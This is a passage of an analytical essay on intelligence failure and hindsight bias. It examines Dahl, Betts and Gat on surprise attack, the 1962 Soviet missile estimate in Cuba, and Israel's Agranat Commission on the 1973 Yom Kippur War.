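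Erik Dahl concluded in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that success in preventing surprise attacks depends on precise tactical intelligence and on leaders who are willing to listen to it and act. He thought these mattered more than greater imagination or better analysis. Tactical intelligence gives details such as the place and time of an attack, while strategic warning indicates that an enemy is dangerous and war is near.

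Reviewers disagree about what he found at Pearl Harbor. According to one review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he concluded that tactical intelligence was lacking and that leaders also responded poorly. According to another in the same journal, he concluded that information was available, analysed and presented at both Pearl Harbor and Midway. The two accounts are compatible if the information before Pearl Harbor was mostly strategic. Washington certainly had strategic warning, and according to an article in Small Wars Journal, Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise but not a strategic one under the CIA's definition.

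Dahl avoids selecting on the outcome by including successes as well as failures. His appendix covers unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. The sample is still uneven, since the public is more likely to hear of a plot that the police broke up than of one that its planners dropped.

The comparison with Midway is also imperfect, because the United States and Japan were already at war by the spring of 1942. Nimitz had only to work out where and when the next attack would come, while Kimmel had also had to judge whether there would be a war at all. A report of the same quality is worth more when an attack is already likely, so some of the difference comes from the circumstances and not from better collection or listening.

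The idea of a receptive leader is also circular. Nimitz looks wise for trusting Rochefort because Rochefort was right. If the Japanese had gone somewhere else, historians would probably say he gambled his carriers on one persuasive codebreaker. An inquiry needs a measure of receptiveness that does not depend on the result. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) mentions two conditions that could provide one. At Midway, the intelligence staff knew exactly who should receive the warning, and the recipient understood his own role in responding to it. An inspector could check for both conditions without waiting for an attack.

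The second part of Dahl's formula explains more about 7 December itself than the first does. Richard Frank, in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, complains that histories tend to underplay three immediate warnings that arrived that morning but did not even lead the defenders to get ready. The submarine report and the radar sighting, described above, were clearly tactical warnings, and better codebreaking would not have got them to the right officer any sooner.

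Dahl therefore limits Wohlstetter's argument more than he damages it. There was surely plenty of noise before Midway too, so noise alone cannot cause a surprise. But Wohlstetter never promised that sorting signals from noise more cleverly would prevent the next attack, and in a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis she treated warning as inseparable from decision. In many crises, a government also cannot control whether Dahl's first requirement is met, because a careful enemy may give no precise warning.

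### Who decides what counts as a signal

Wohlstetter described the tendency to notice what one expects as very human. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn, in *Constructing Cassandra*, a study of CIA failures between 1947 and 2001, found this too general. Analysts use hypotheses to sort signals from noise, and Jones and Silberzahn argued that these hypotheses are neither uniform nor random. According to a summary of the book on a biographical page, *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)*, the hypotheses depend on the culture and identity of the unit doing the analysis.

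This extends Wohlstetter's argument and does little to damage it. If the bias were common to all people, every agency would tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody could do much about it. If the bias belongs to a particular agency, an outsider might recognise that agency's blind spots before an attack by looking at whom it hires and which questions it treats as foolish. It would also be fairer to blame the agency, since its leaders could have changed some of those things.

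Cultural explanations fit too easily. After any failure, a critic can find some part of the agency's culture that matches what it missed. A book about failures cannot show how often the same culture led analysts to the right answer. Better evidence would be a case in which two agencies with different cultures read the same file before the event and reached different conclusions.

### Whether failure is inevitable

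In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts took the pessimism further, arguing that strategic intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent them. He reasoned that evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent in judging it, and reforms adopted after one disaster erode before the next. He blamed major failures mostly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. This differs from a simple reading of Wohlstetter, in which the truth gets lost among other reports before it reaches anyone who could use it.

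Betts thought the usual remedies were either impractical, because leaders have so little time, or likely to create new problems. The remedies he doubted include consolidating the agencies and preparing for the worst case. The false alarms counted in the first section show the difficulty of the latter. The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, the 2007 book in which Betts returned to the subject, gives further examples of the conflicts he had in mind: policymakers cannot have both several competing opinions and a single coordinated line, or analysis that is both honest about complexity and unambiguous.

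One of his footnotes quotes an old joke about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless because they missed both world wars.

Betts's case supports the claim that agencies will inevitably miss some attacks, but not that any particular miss was inevitable. An agency that caught nine out of every ten attacks, an extraordinary record, would have only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of catching 20 in a row, so over a long enough period it would almost certainly miss one. It may still have been able to catch the one it missed. An official who defends a particular failure by saying that failures are inevitable confuses these two claims.

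Betts did not draw that conclusion himself. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) quotes him as writing that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", and reports that he still favoured incremental reform. Even so, the argument is convenient for an agency that does not want to change, and a recent dispute in Israel was about this point.

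Azar Gat, an Israeli scholar, argued in 2024 that all of the dozen or so attempts in the twentieth century to open a war with a surprise attack succeeded. Avner Barnea replied in *Strategic Surprise*, published in March 2025 by the Israeli research institute INSS, that Israel should not accept surprise as almost inevitable. Two earlier inquiries had recommended major reforms to Israeli intelligence. Barnea wrote that the agencies had adopted none of them, but nobody can know what the agencies would have detected if they had.

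That is a fair complaint about Israel, but Barnea does not show that reform works. He admires the United States for carrying out dozens of significant intelligence reforms since 1947, but it was still surprised in 2001. Gat answered that no reform by any country had changed the result in any of his cases.

Gat's count is less conclusive than it sounds, though. When a government detects the preparations and the enemy calls off the attack, historians may never learn that one was planned, so the count would miss it. The count also excludes Midway, because Gat includes only attacks that begin a war.

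He also denied having called surprise nearly inevitable, and wrote that warning can be partial. In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israel saw the Syrian army massing and increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, although its analysts did not expect Syria to attack. He thinks the Golan would have fallen without those tanks and a last-minute mobilisation. Since no country can stay on high alert permanently, Gat wants Israel to keep a minimum level of readiness that would prevent a total catastrophe if no warning came. This is close to Wohlstetter's advice that plans must work without certainty, but easier to check. If a government writes the minimum down in advance, an inquiry can compare it with what the border units had, without having to decide whether anyone should have seen the attack coming.

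## The 1962 estimate that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, the American intelligence agencies approved a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base strategic nuclear missiles there, but the first missiles had already landed. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, the missiles were on the island for five weeks before American intelligence found them.

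Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote a defence of the estimate in 1964. His defence is unusually easy to check because several other reviewers examined the same files.

### What the analysts concluded

The analysts knew that a large military build-up was under way. Amy Zegart notes in a 2012 Hoover Institution essay that about 70 ships had brought weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, at least three times as many as in the first half of the year. The analysts thought the build-up was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They also thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines and short-range missiles (McAuliffe, *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, 1992).

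The analysts conceded that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from putting medium- and intermediate-range missiles or a submarine base in Cuba, and they thought the base was more likely. But they judged that either "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean that Moscow had become far more willing to take risks. According to Zegart, they also reasoned that the Soviet Union had never put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites, would have trouble controlling them from so far away, and almost certainly knew that the United States would react dangerously.

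On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed a medium-range missile site near San Cristóbal in western Cuba. The Soviet Union later said it had delivered 42 missiles, a figure the CIA thought consistent with its own evidence.

In the body of the estimate, the analysts advised readers to examine the possibility of missiles carefully, even though it ran against current Soviet policy. They left this advice out of the conclusions. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the omission in its February 1963 report, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*. The criticism does not depend on hindsight, because any reader could have compared the body with the conclusions on the day the estimate came out.

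### Kent's defence

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that his office had "come down on the wrong side", but argued that no method could reliably predict a foreign government's actions from the kind of evidence it had. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's Inspector General later found eight that might relate to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or possibly three of these should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but wrote that none had arrived before his office finished the estimate. He doubted that anyone would have picked them out even if they had, because the many reports could be used to support or refute almost any hypothesis.

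The Inspector General's staff partly agreed, writing in the CIA's *Handling of Raw Intelligence Information During Cuban Arms Build-up* that none of the eight reports was of high quality on its own and that an officer could scarcely be blamed for thinking them useless. The advisory board listed 35 indicators, but admitted that it had a perspective the agencies had lacked. It used a looser test, counting such things as the arrival of Soviet rocket specialists. So three groups of readers, who all knew that the missiles had been in Cuba, found 35, eight and at most three serious warnings in much the same material. This supports Levite's complaint that Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise depends largely on knowing the outcome.

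Kent was nearly right about the timing. *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009), by Kenneth Michael Absher, who worked on the estimate as a junior analyst, describes three of the reports that led to the discovery of the missiles. In one, Castro's personal pilot boasted on 9 September of mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets, but the agencies did not receive the report until 20 September. In another, a refugee had seen a convoy of long trailers in Havana on the night of 12 September. He drew the tail fin of the object on one trailer and identified the object from photographs as a medium-range missile. His account went out on 27 September.

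The third report is a possible exception. An agent described a guarded zone in western Cuba where secret work was going on, "believed to be concerned with missiles". Absher writes that the agencies had this report on 18 September, one day before they approved the estimate, but he also writes that the agent posted it from Cuba by international mail on 15 September, which leaves only three days for it to arrive. The Soviets were also building anti-aircraft missile sites, which fitted the agent's phrase equally well. The report was not enough to show whether there were strategic missiles in Cuba, but it gave the corners of the zone precisely enough to direct the U-2 there in October.

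Kent's explanation for not revising the estimate before 14 October is weaker. He thought the late reports would only have softened the words "highly unlikely", and that senior officials had promptly received them anyway as current intelligence. The Inspector General found that the raw reports circulated normally. But from 6 September, a presidential ban kept information about offensive weapons out of the agencies' regular publications. The President's own daily summary was exempt from the ban, yet it contained no hint of an offensive build-up either. The Inspector General's staff thought the ban had prolonged scepticism "until the eleventh hour".

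### Worst cases and Khrushchev's mistake

Kent also argued against worst-case estimates, in which an analyst lists the worst things an enemy could do and predicts that the enemy may do them all. Congressional investigators can never fault such an analyst for failing to warn. But his readers either grow tired of false alarms and ignore him when the danger is real, or become frightened and choose a drastically wrong policy.

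That is a good argument against telling the President in September that missiles were likely, but not against telling him that they were unlikely but possible, and roughly how possible. In *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process*, Lyman Kirkpatrick (1963), then the CIA's executive director, passed on a review by three consultants who proposed something similar. They had noticed that too many readers took "probably not" to mean "never", and suggested wording such as "at least a twenty per cent chance", and a chance that high would have justified sending a plane to look.

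Kent's best-known claim is that his office missed the decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The analysts had thought that the United States would never accept missiles in Cuba. When Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, Kent took this as proof that they, unlike Moscow, had read the American mood correctly.

Here Kent was judging Khrushchev's decision by its outcome. The advisory board thought the Soviet move had come dangerously close to success, and if it had succeeded, Kent could hardly have called it a mistake. Even though it failed, Khrushchev got a public American promise not to invade Cuba and an implicit one to remove American missiles from Turkey. His retreat alone doesn't prove that the gamble was reckless, though it may have been.

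The timing also undermines Kent's defense of the estimate. Kent distinguished facts that an enemy knows and analysts do not, such as how many bombers the enemy has, from matters nobody can know because nobody has decided them yet. He defended the estimate as a forecast of a decision, and wrote that no process could predict when an enemy was about to make a dramatically wrong one. But according to Zegart, Khrushchev had made his decision between May and June. By 19 September, the equipment that American analysts were trying to detect was already at sea or on the ground. They could not have known this, but they did know that photographs could show what was in Cuba that week.

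### What the analysts took for granted

Michael Douglas Smith reviewed Kent's article for the CIA's journal in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). He found that Kent already knew most of the traps the agency now teaches analysts to avoid, but that this knowledge had not prevented the error. The estimate depended on the assumption that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had questioned or tested it. He suggested that if the analysts had written the assumption down, they might have qualified their prediction, and Washington might have told Moscow plainly how it felt about Castro.

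Stating the assumption would have made the estimate more honest, but it probably would not have stopped the missiles. Kennedy warned publicly on 4 and 13 September that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviets put offensive weapons in Cuba, but the deployment continued. Absher doubts that Khrushchev could have reversed it by then in response to public warnings alone. A clear statement in April, before Khrushchev decided to send the missiles, would have had a better chance of preventing the deployment.

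Smith also accuses the analysts of treating Khrushchev as a Russian-speaking version of a rational Western politician. The consultants of 1963 were more precise. They thought the Soviet decision was compatible with rational calculation, and that the analysts had been right to regard the Soviet leaders as cautious but wrong to assume they had the same information as Washington. A cautious leader can take a risk he thinks is low. Kirkpatrick complained that the consultants were closely associated with the estimates office, and their diagnosis does favor the office. But it explains why Khrushchev retreated so carefully in October, which a theory of Soviet recklessness does not.

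The consultants were harsher about how the analysts had judged what the Soviets might gain. From January until early September, the analysts repeatedly wrote that missiles in Cuba would add little to Soviet strength, because long-range missiles in the Soviet Union already covered the same American targets. Yet months earlier, American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union had only a few of those long-range missiles. A careful editor could have noticed this contradiction in the summer without any information from Cuba.

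In the estimate of 19 September, the analysts finally acknowledged the advantage but did not point out that they had changed their minds. One of the consultants read the whole series in order and still missed the change. The analysts also continued to treat a missile deployment as highly unlikely. Learning that an enemy stands to gain more from a risky action should usually raise the estimated chance that he will try it, at least a little.

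Smith reports another criticism, that the analysts raised the right hypothesis and then dismissed it for lack of evidence. Taken alone, this criticism is hindsight, since the analysts dismissed other hypotheses for the same reason and nobody criticizes them for that. But Kent admits to a gap in the argument. His office had concluded that the Soviets wanted to deter an American attack on Cuba, but it didn't ask whether they might think nuclear missiles would deter one better. According to Smith, Khrushchev calculated that once the missiles were ready to fire, the United States would not dare to act. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, attributes the failure chiefly to a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that Americans underestimated the strength of the Soviets' defensive motives.

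Historians with access to Soviet records still disagree about which motive mattered most. Smith cites research that puts the defence of Cuba first, while Absher thinks Khrushchev mainly wanted to catch up with the United States in missiles. Inquiries should consider this disagreement when they fault analysts for misreading a leader's mind.

### Four reassuring estimates

Zegart objects to Kent's line of defence. She thinks it odd to blame an adversary for being unpredictable when warning analysts should be looking for unusual behaviour. Between January and September 1962, the agencies issued four estimates on Cuba, all reassuring about the prospect of a Soviet base there. By September the shipments were plainly abnormal, but the analysts still wrote that Soviet policy was "fundamentally unaltered".

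Zegart attributes the mistaken estimate to how the agencies were organised. She argues that asking what happened to each signal after someone found it matters more than counting signals, because the agencies scattered them among offices that did not share them. She also blames pressure for consensus and for consistency with earlier judgments in her summary of the argument in *Failing History* (Zegart 2012).

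The evidence for pressure towards consensus is weak. Before sending the estimate for approval, Kent called in his entire staff and asked each person by name, including the most junior, whether he agreed with the CIA's director, John McCone, who expected missiles. Absher was there and remembers nobody agreeing. People may hesitate to disagree with a boss who asks them in public, but the consultants concluded that the worst mistakes of 1962 were judgments that nearly everyone in the agencies shared. They found no sign that anyone had suppressed a better view. A more plausible explanation for the error is a tendency to stay consistent with earlier estimates. The consultants wanted analysts to mark every passage repeated from an earlier estimate, hoping this would make people re-examine it.

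The advisory board was similarly severe, blaming the "near-total intelligence surprise" largely on a malfunction in how the agencies assessed and reported indicators. Nobody had regularly compiled the indicators for the President and his advisers as they accumulated, and showing a few raw reports to White House staff was a poor substitute. This is a fair criticism of the system, but a compilation made before 19 September might still not have changed the estimate, because the best reports came later.

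### The missing photographs

Zegart's argument about organisation fits the aerial photography better than it fits the agents' reports. No U-2 flew over the interior of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, a gap of 39 days. On 8 September, China shot down a U-2 flown by a Chinese Nationalist pilot, using the same kind of anti-aircraft missile that the Soviets were installing in Cuba. At a meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, questioned whether the flights over Cuba were necessary. Officials replaced one long flight with four shorter ones. Bad weather then caused further delays, and the next successful flight, on 26 September, stayed off the coast.

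Kent's office wrote its estimate during this gap. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the centre that interpreted the photographs, told Kent that there had been no coverage of the interior since 5 September. Kent cut him off, saying it was "another ball game" that they should stay out of. Absher did not know about the gap, and recalls his colleagues assuming that the planes had flown and found nothing. Even in 1964, Kent wrote that the aerial photography of September had failed to spot signs of missile sites, which implied that the planes had been looking for them.

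Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that an analyst gives the missiles a 10% chance, and that good photographs of the whole island would reveal them 80% of the time. If the photographs show nothing, the chance falls to about 2%:

P(missiles | clear photographs) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If no plane has flown, the chance that the missiles are there is still 10%. An analyst who confuses the two situations underestimates that chance by a factor of about five.

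The analysts made a similar error about troops. They wrote that a missile base would require a conspicuously larger number of Soviet personnel, and they believed that about 4,000 were in Cuba. Americans learned 25 years later that the true number was 41,900. Nobody can blame the analysts for not knowing that figure, but they had little reason to be confident that they would notice such a large increase.

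The effect of the missing flights is harder to judge. Absher dates the start of work at San Cristóbal to between 15 and 20 September. A plane that photographed the area on 12 September might therefore have found nothing and made the analysts more confident in their wrong estimate. Flights in the last week of September would have had a much better chance of detecting the work. Rusk's fear also had some basis, since a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October and killed the pilot.

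The decision to limit the flights was therefore a defensible choice between two dangers. The failures were that the estimate did not account for the gap and that, according to the advisory board, the committee approving the flights did not fully know how long its own changes had delayed them. Anyone with a map and a calendar could have found both problems on 18 September, whether or not there were missiles in Cuba.

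The officials involved also disputed who was responsible. The board criticised the intelligence agencies for not proposing enough flights, while Absher blames Rusk and Bundy. *March 1963*, a State Department list of documents, includes an exchange in which the department sought changes to McCone's account of the flights.

Some later writers think the gap has had too much attention. A reviewer in the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* asks why experts should spend more time than they have to on "an intelligence failure that did not happen". The question reflects outcome bias in the agencies' favour. By 27 October, American analysts believed that five of the six medium-range sites were fully operational. If the clouds over Cuba had lasted two more weeks, the same decisions about flights would probably be among the most criticised in the history of intelligence.

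### Whether McCone reasoned better

McCone warned Kennedy or his senior advisers four times between 10 and 23 August that he expected offensive missiles in Cuba. He had no direct evidence, but he reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles were not protecting airfields, so they were probably there to stop American planes from seeing something else. In September, on his honeymoon in France, he cabled that the defences seemed to exceed those the Soviets gave most of their satellites.

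The argument was reasonable but not conclusive. Castro had an obvious need for stronger defences than Bulgaria did, because the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba the year before. McCone was also wrong about some details. On 10 August he told Kennedy he believed launch sites were already under construction, but in Absher's chronology the work began in September.

McCone later remembered his argument as stronger than it had been, so an inquiry should judge him by what he wrote at the time. In his cable of 10 September 1962, he called it "quite possible" that the defences were meant to hide missiles that would arrive later. In a 1988 interview, he said that by that point in 1962 "there was nothing else to ship to Cuba but missiles".

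One correct forecast cannot show that McCone was a better forecaster than Kent's staff. An official who always expected the worst of Moscow would have made the same prediction, so someone would have to score McCone's other forecasts to tell whether he was more skilled or only more pessimistic. One study that Smith quotes finds "no interesting general lesson" in his dissent. That seems too dismissive, because McCone also pressed for a test that could have proved him wrong. When he returned in late September and saw a map of what the U-2s had covered, he told Rusk and the other officials responsible that he could not say there were no missiles in Cuba. He then pushed for the flights that found them. His advice would have been sound even if the photographs had shown no missiles.

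### Cuba and Pearl Harbor compared

In 1965, Wohlstetter published her essay comparing the two surprises. Zegart counts her among the writers who thought the odds of picking out the right signals in 1962 were terrible. They may have been, but the American government had far more room for error than Kimmel and Short. Missile sites take weeks to build and stay in one place, so the agencies could miss them for more than a month and still find them in time. The carriers that attacked Hawaii kept moving, and the defenders had less than an hour between the first radar sighting and the first bombs.

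Kennedy also had time to change his mind after the warning came. Zegart writes that if Kennedy had decided on the first day of the crisis instead of the seventh, he would have ordered an air strike, which could well have started a nuclear war. The better result in 1962 is therefore weak evidence that American analysts had become better at reading warnings since 1941.

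## Israel's Agranat Commission on the Yom Kippur War of 1973

Israel had less than ten hours to decide how to respond in 1973, far less than the days Kennedy had in 1962. At about 2 p.m. on 6 October, during the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died, according to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

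Israel could not afford a large standing army. Reservists made up two-thirds of its battlefield strength, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, and they needed warning to reach the front in time. Shortly before midnight on 5 October, an Egyptian spy named Ashraf Marwan met Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day (The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*). At about 4:30 a.m. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, told the army to expect war at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m.

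During the war, Prime Minister Golda Meir promised her cabinet an orderly investigation in which "heads would not roll", according to Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*. Public pressure led the government to appoint a commission that November under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. Its five members heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions, and their 35-page first report covered only the period before the fighting (JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*).

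### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974) put most of the blame on Zeira and his research department, the only body in the country that assessed intelligence. It said they had clung to a belief known as "the conception" and used it to explain away many warnings. Zeira had also promised the army that he could always warn of an all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise.

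The conception was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

Good evidence supported the first part. Israel had reliable information that Egypt's leaders doubted they could retake the Sinai Peninsula, which Egypt had lost in 1967, without better aircraft or missiles. Egypt had also massed troops along the canal in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. The second part was correct, since Syria attacked together with Egypt.

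But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed his plans and decided on a limited war, in which his army would take part of Sinai under the cover of its air defences to start negotiations over the rest. The analysts were probably still right that Egypt could not win a large war, but they wrongly concluded that it would therefore not fight. American planners had reasoned in much the same way about Japan in 1941. Zamir later claimed to have reported the new strategy, and Zeira denied that he had, so it is hard to say how much the analysts could have known.

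The analysts also made a logical mistake that they could have found without knowing Sadat's plans. They assumed that Syria would attack only with Egypt, so any sign that Syria was about to attack was also evidence that Egypt was. They used the assumption only to infer that Syria would not attack because Egypt would not. *Israel* (1974), a fuller translation of the report in the Journal of Palestine Studies, describes a meeting that Meir held on 3 October. Brigadier General Arye Shalev, the head of research, told her that a joint war was unlikely because the two countries had not changed their view of the balance of forces in Sinai. Nobody at the meeting disagreed, and Meir scheduled a cabinet discussion of the border situation for 7 October.

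Zeira's promise of a timely warning is even easier to fault. Israeli intelligence had failed to warn of an Egyptian deployment along the border in 1960 and had misread the approach of war in 1967. The commission found no grounds for "such an absolute undertaking", and anyone who looked at that record in 1972 could have reached the same conclusion.

### The false alarm of spring 1973

In the spring of 1973, reports from Marwan and other sources indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, began preparing the army for war. Zeira, who had been in his post for about six months, correctly doubted that war was coming. Defense News' *40 Years Later* says that the warning led to a partial call-up of reservists, and that sceptics later used it to dismiss more precise warnings as disinformation.

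The usual account is that this expensive false alarm made Israel's leaders reluctant to mobilise in October. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* disputes much of this account. It argues from records of the time that the reservists came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that the army's other preparations were for the medium and long term. If so, the alarm cost less than people remember. The false alarm could still have damaged Marwan's credibility and strengthened Zeira's, since both depended on whether the attack came.

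Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft had arrived in Egypt in April, and the same article argues that this met the analysts' own condition for war under the conception and was the real reason for the concern that spring. A few borrowed squadrons would hardly have paralysed the Israeli air force, so the analysts could have argued that the condition was still unmet. But if they had treated it as met in April, they needed a new reason to call war unlikely in October. An investigator could check this by comparing the April and October assessments, without using the outcome.

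### The warnings of that autumn

The table sets the main warnings beside the reasons for doubting them at the time.

| Date | Warning | Reason to doubt it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months earlier | Marwan supplies Egypt's plan for crossing the canal | Armies plan for wars they may never fight | The Jewish Chronicle |
| 24 September | Israel's northern commander worries that new Syrian deployments leave him too little warning | The deployments included anti-aircraft missiles, which are defensive | *Israel* |
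| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan tells Meir that the Syrian army is in "pre-jump positions" | Syria might fear an Israeli attack | Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* |
| 1 October | Marwan warns of war | The attack expected in May had not come | Ginsburg |
| Early October | Egypt and Syria mass forces of unprecedented size | Egypt had held similar exercises before | Agranat Commission |
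| By 5 October | The Soviet Union evacuates personnel from Syria | Zeira had no clear explanation | Defense News |
| 5 October, near midnight | Marwan says the attack will come the next day | As for 1 October | The Jewish Chronicle |

Hussein's warning was better evidence than a general complaint about tension, because he did not predict war at every meeting. He had also met Israeli officials in May and August, and Brookings' *Enigma* says that both times he called the situation in the region unsustainable but raised no alarm. The Soviet evacuation was probably the strongest sign before Marwan's last message, because an Egyptian exercise would not explain why Soviet personnel were leaving Syria.

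Zeira defended his reading of the build-up by pointing to its history. He told the commission that an officer who sees such data "for the fourth time" takes it as a drill. That is a fair use of experience, but three quiet exercises are not much experience. Suppose that every build-up had a one-in-five chance of ending in war. Three in a row would still pass quietly about half the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

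The earlier exercises therefore could not justify an estimate of "low" probability, let alone the "lower than low" that the commission quotes. Most of the confidence in that estimate must have come from the conception.

A defender of the analysts can say that the commission called a reasonable belief a fixation because it proved wrong. Words such as "obdurate" and "doctrinaire" do seem to judge the belief by its outcome. If Egypt had stayed quiet in October, the same firmness would have looked like good judgment, as it had in May. This defence works for the belief, at least until the spring, but much less well for the analysts' degree of certainty, because by 5 October they had several signs from different sources, including at least one they could not explain.

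### Whom the commission blamed

The commission recommended that the government remove Zeira and Shalev from their posts and end Elazar's appointment. It also recommended suspending Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, until it finished investigating the fighting. It cleared Dayan by "the criterion of reasonable conduct", because he had followed the advice of Elazar and Zeira. It praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack.

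The finding against Elazar relies less on hindsight than the finding against the analysts, because it concerns preparedness. The commission thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, since enemy forces were on full alert, and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. It also found that the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone if the warning failed, a gap that an inspection could have revealed in peacetime.

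As a precaution, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front on 5 October, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019), which credits him with a clear approach to managing risk. Elazar maintained that he would have mobilised sooner if he had received more of the information (Jewish Virtual Library, *The Agranat Commission*).

The commission applied its standard unevenly. It accepted Dayan's reliance on Zeira as an excuse but not Elazar's, although Dayan had visited the Golan on 26 September, warned the Syrians and seen the front reinforced. If the size of the enemy forces should have led Elazar to recommend a call-up, it should also have led Dayan to ask for one. Dayan told the commission that Elazar was "not my personal driver" and could have pressed him harder.

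Oren argues that the commission was strongly biased towards the politicians. He writes that Meir and Dayan were confident the army could easily repel an invasion, and thought acting on the warnings would be worse than waiting, especially three weeks before an election. If so, a higher estimate of the likelihood of war from Zeira might not have changed their decision. Meir had also heard Hussein's warning in person, but the public did not learn of it for another 15 years. Oren also claims that Yigael Yadin, the commission's senior military member, was lenient because he wanted a place in Meir's cabinet. The evidence of uneven treatment does not depend on this claim about his motive.

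Many Israelis reached a similar view at once. Thousands demonstrated, and Meir announced her government's resignation nine days after the report came out. The commission later cautioned that too much criticism of the army and its intelligence would distort the picture, since most servicemen had done their jobs well before the war (JTA's *Second Agranat Committee Report Cautions Against Too Much Criticism of Army Intelligence*). Its final report still placed no blame on the political leaders, an omission criticised in JTA's *Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment*.

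### The listening devices

The most serious charge against Zeira concerns what he told his superiors, and it hardly depends on whether he should have foreseen the war. Israel had planted listening devices in Egypt that officials called the "special means of collection". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they could pick up telephone and cable traffic as well as conversations in the rooms with the telephones. Meir and Dayan were certain that these devices would reveal any preparations for an attack.

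The devices were off for most of the week before the war. A few months earlier, Egypt had accidentally obtained one of them. From June 1973 the Israelis used the others only for tests of a few hours every few weeks, and only Zeira could authorise their use (Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*). Colonel Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, testified that he asked Zeira to switch them on two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. Zeira refused until midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack.

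Zeira's refusal was a judgment about risk, and outcome bias could make it look worse than it was. Egypt might have discovered the other devices, and Israel would then have lost them for a later crisis. Digli did not expect war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to justify using everything available. His argument was better, because Zeira regarded the devices as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong, and they could not serve that purpose while they were off.

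Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, makes a different charge, that Zeira deliberately misled Elazar and Dayan into believing that the devices were on. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Elazar had become uneasy about the build-up and asked about the devices four or five days before the war. If Zeira misled him, he was culpable whether or not Egypt attacked. The deception would also have done more damage than a mistaken estimate, because Elazar would have taken silence from the devices as evidence of peace, much as Kent's colleagues had misread the missing U-2 flights.

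Zeira denied the charge, but other researchers support at least part of it. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* concludes from the declassified testimony that Dayan "may have been misled" when he asked. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, concluded from the published evidence that Zeira misled his superiors, and that the conception does not convincingly explain why. But Raz thinks Dayan knew the devices were off, because Dayan wanted the Arab states to strike first. That theory needs stronger evidence than a match between Zeira's conduct and Dayan's policy. If it were true, the commission would have had even less reason to clear Dayan.

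Bar-Joseph also considers the devices the key to the whole surprise, but the case that Zeira's behaviour caused the surprise is weaker than the case that he behaved badly. The devices gave no clear sign of an attack during the few hours they were on shortly before the war, and nobody can know what several more days of listening would have produced.

In its published report, the commission wrote only that Zeira had failed to take "additional measures that were at his disposal", which presumably included the devices. According to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, the government opened the report to the public in 1995 but withheld intelligence matters, and it released almost all of the remaining material only in 2006. The testimony about the devices became public around the war's fortieth anniversary. Because the details about the devices were secret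 for decades, Israelis argued mainly about the conception, the charge most influenced by hindsight, rather than about the devices, a charge that would have been valid even without a war.

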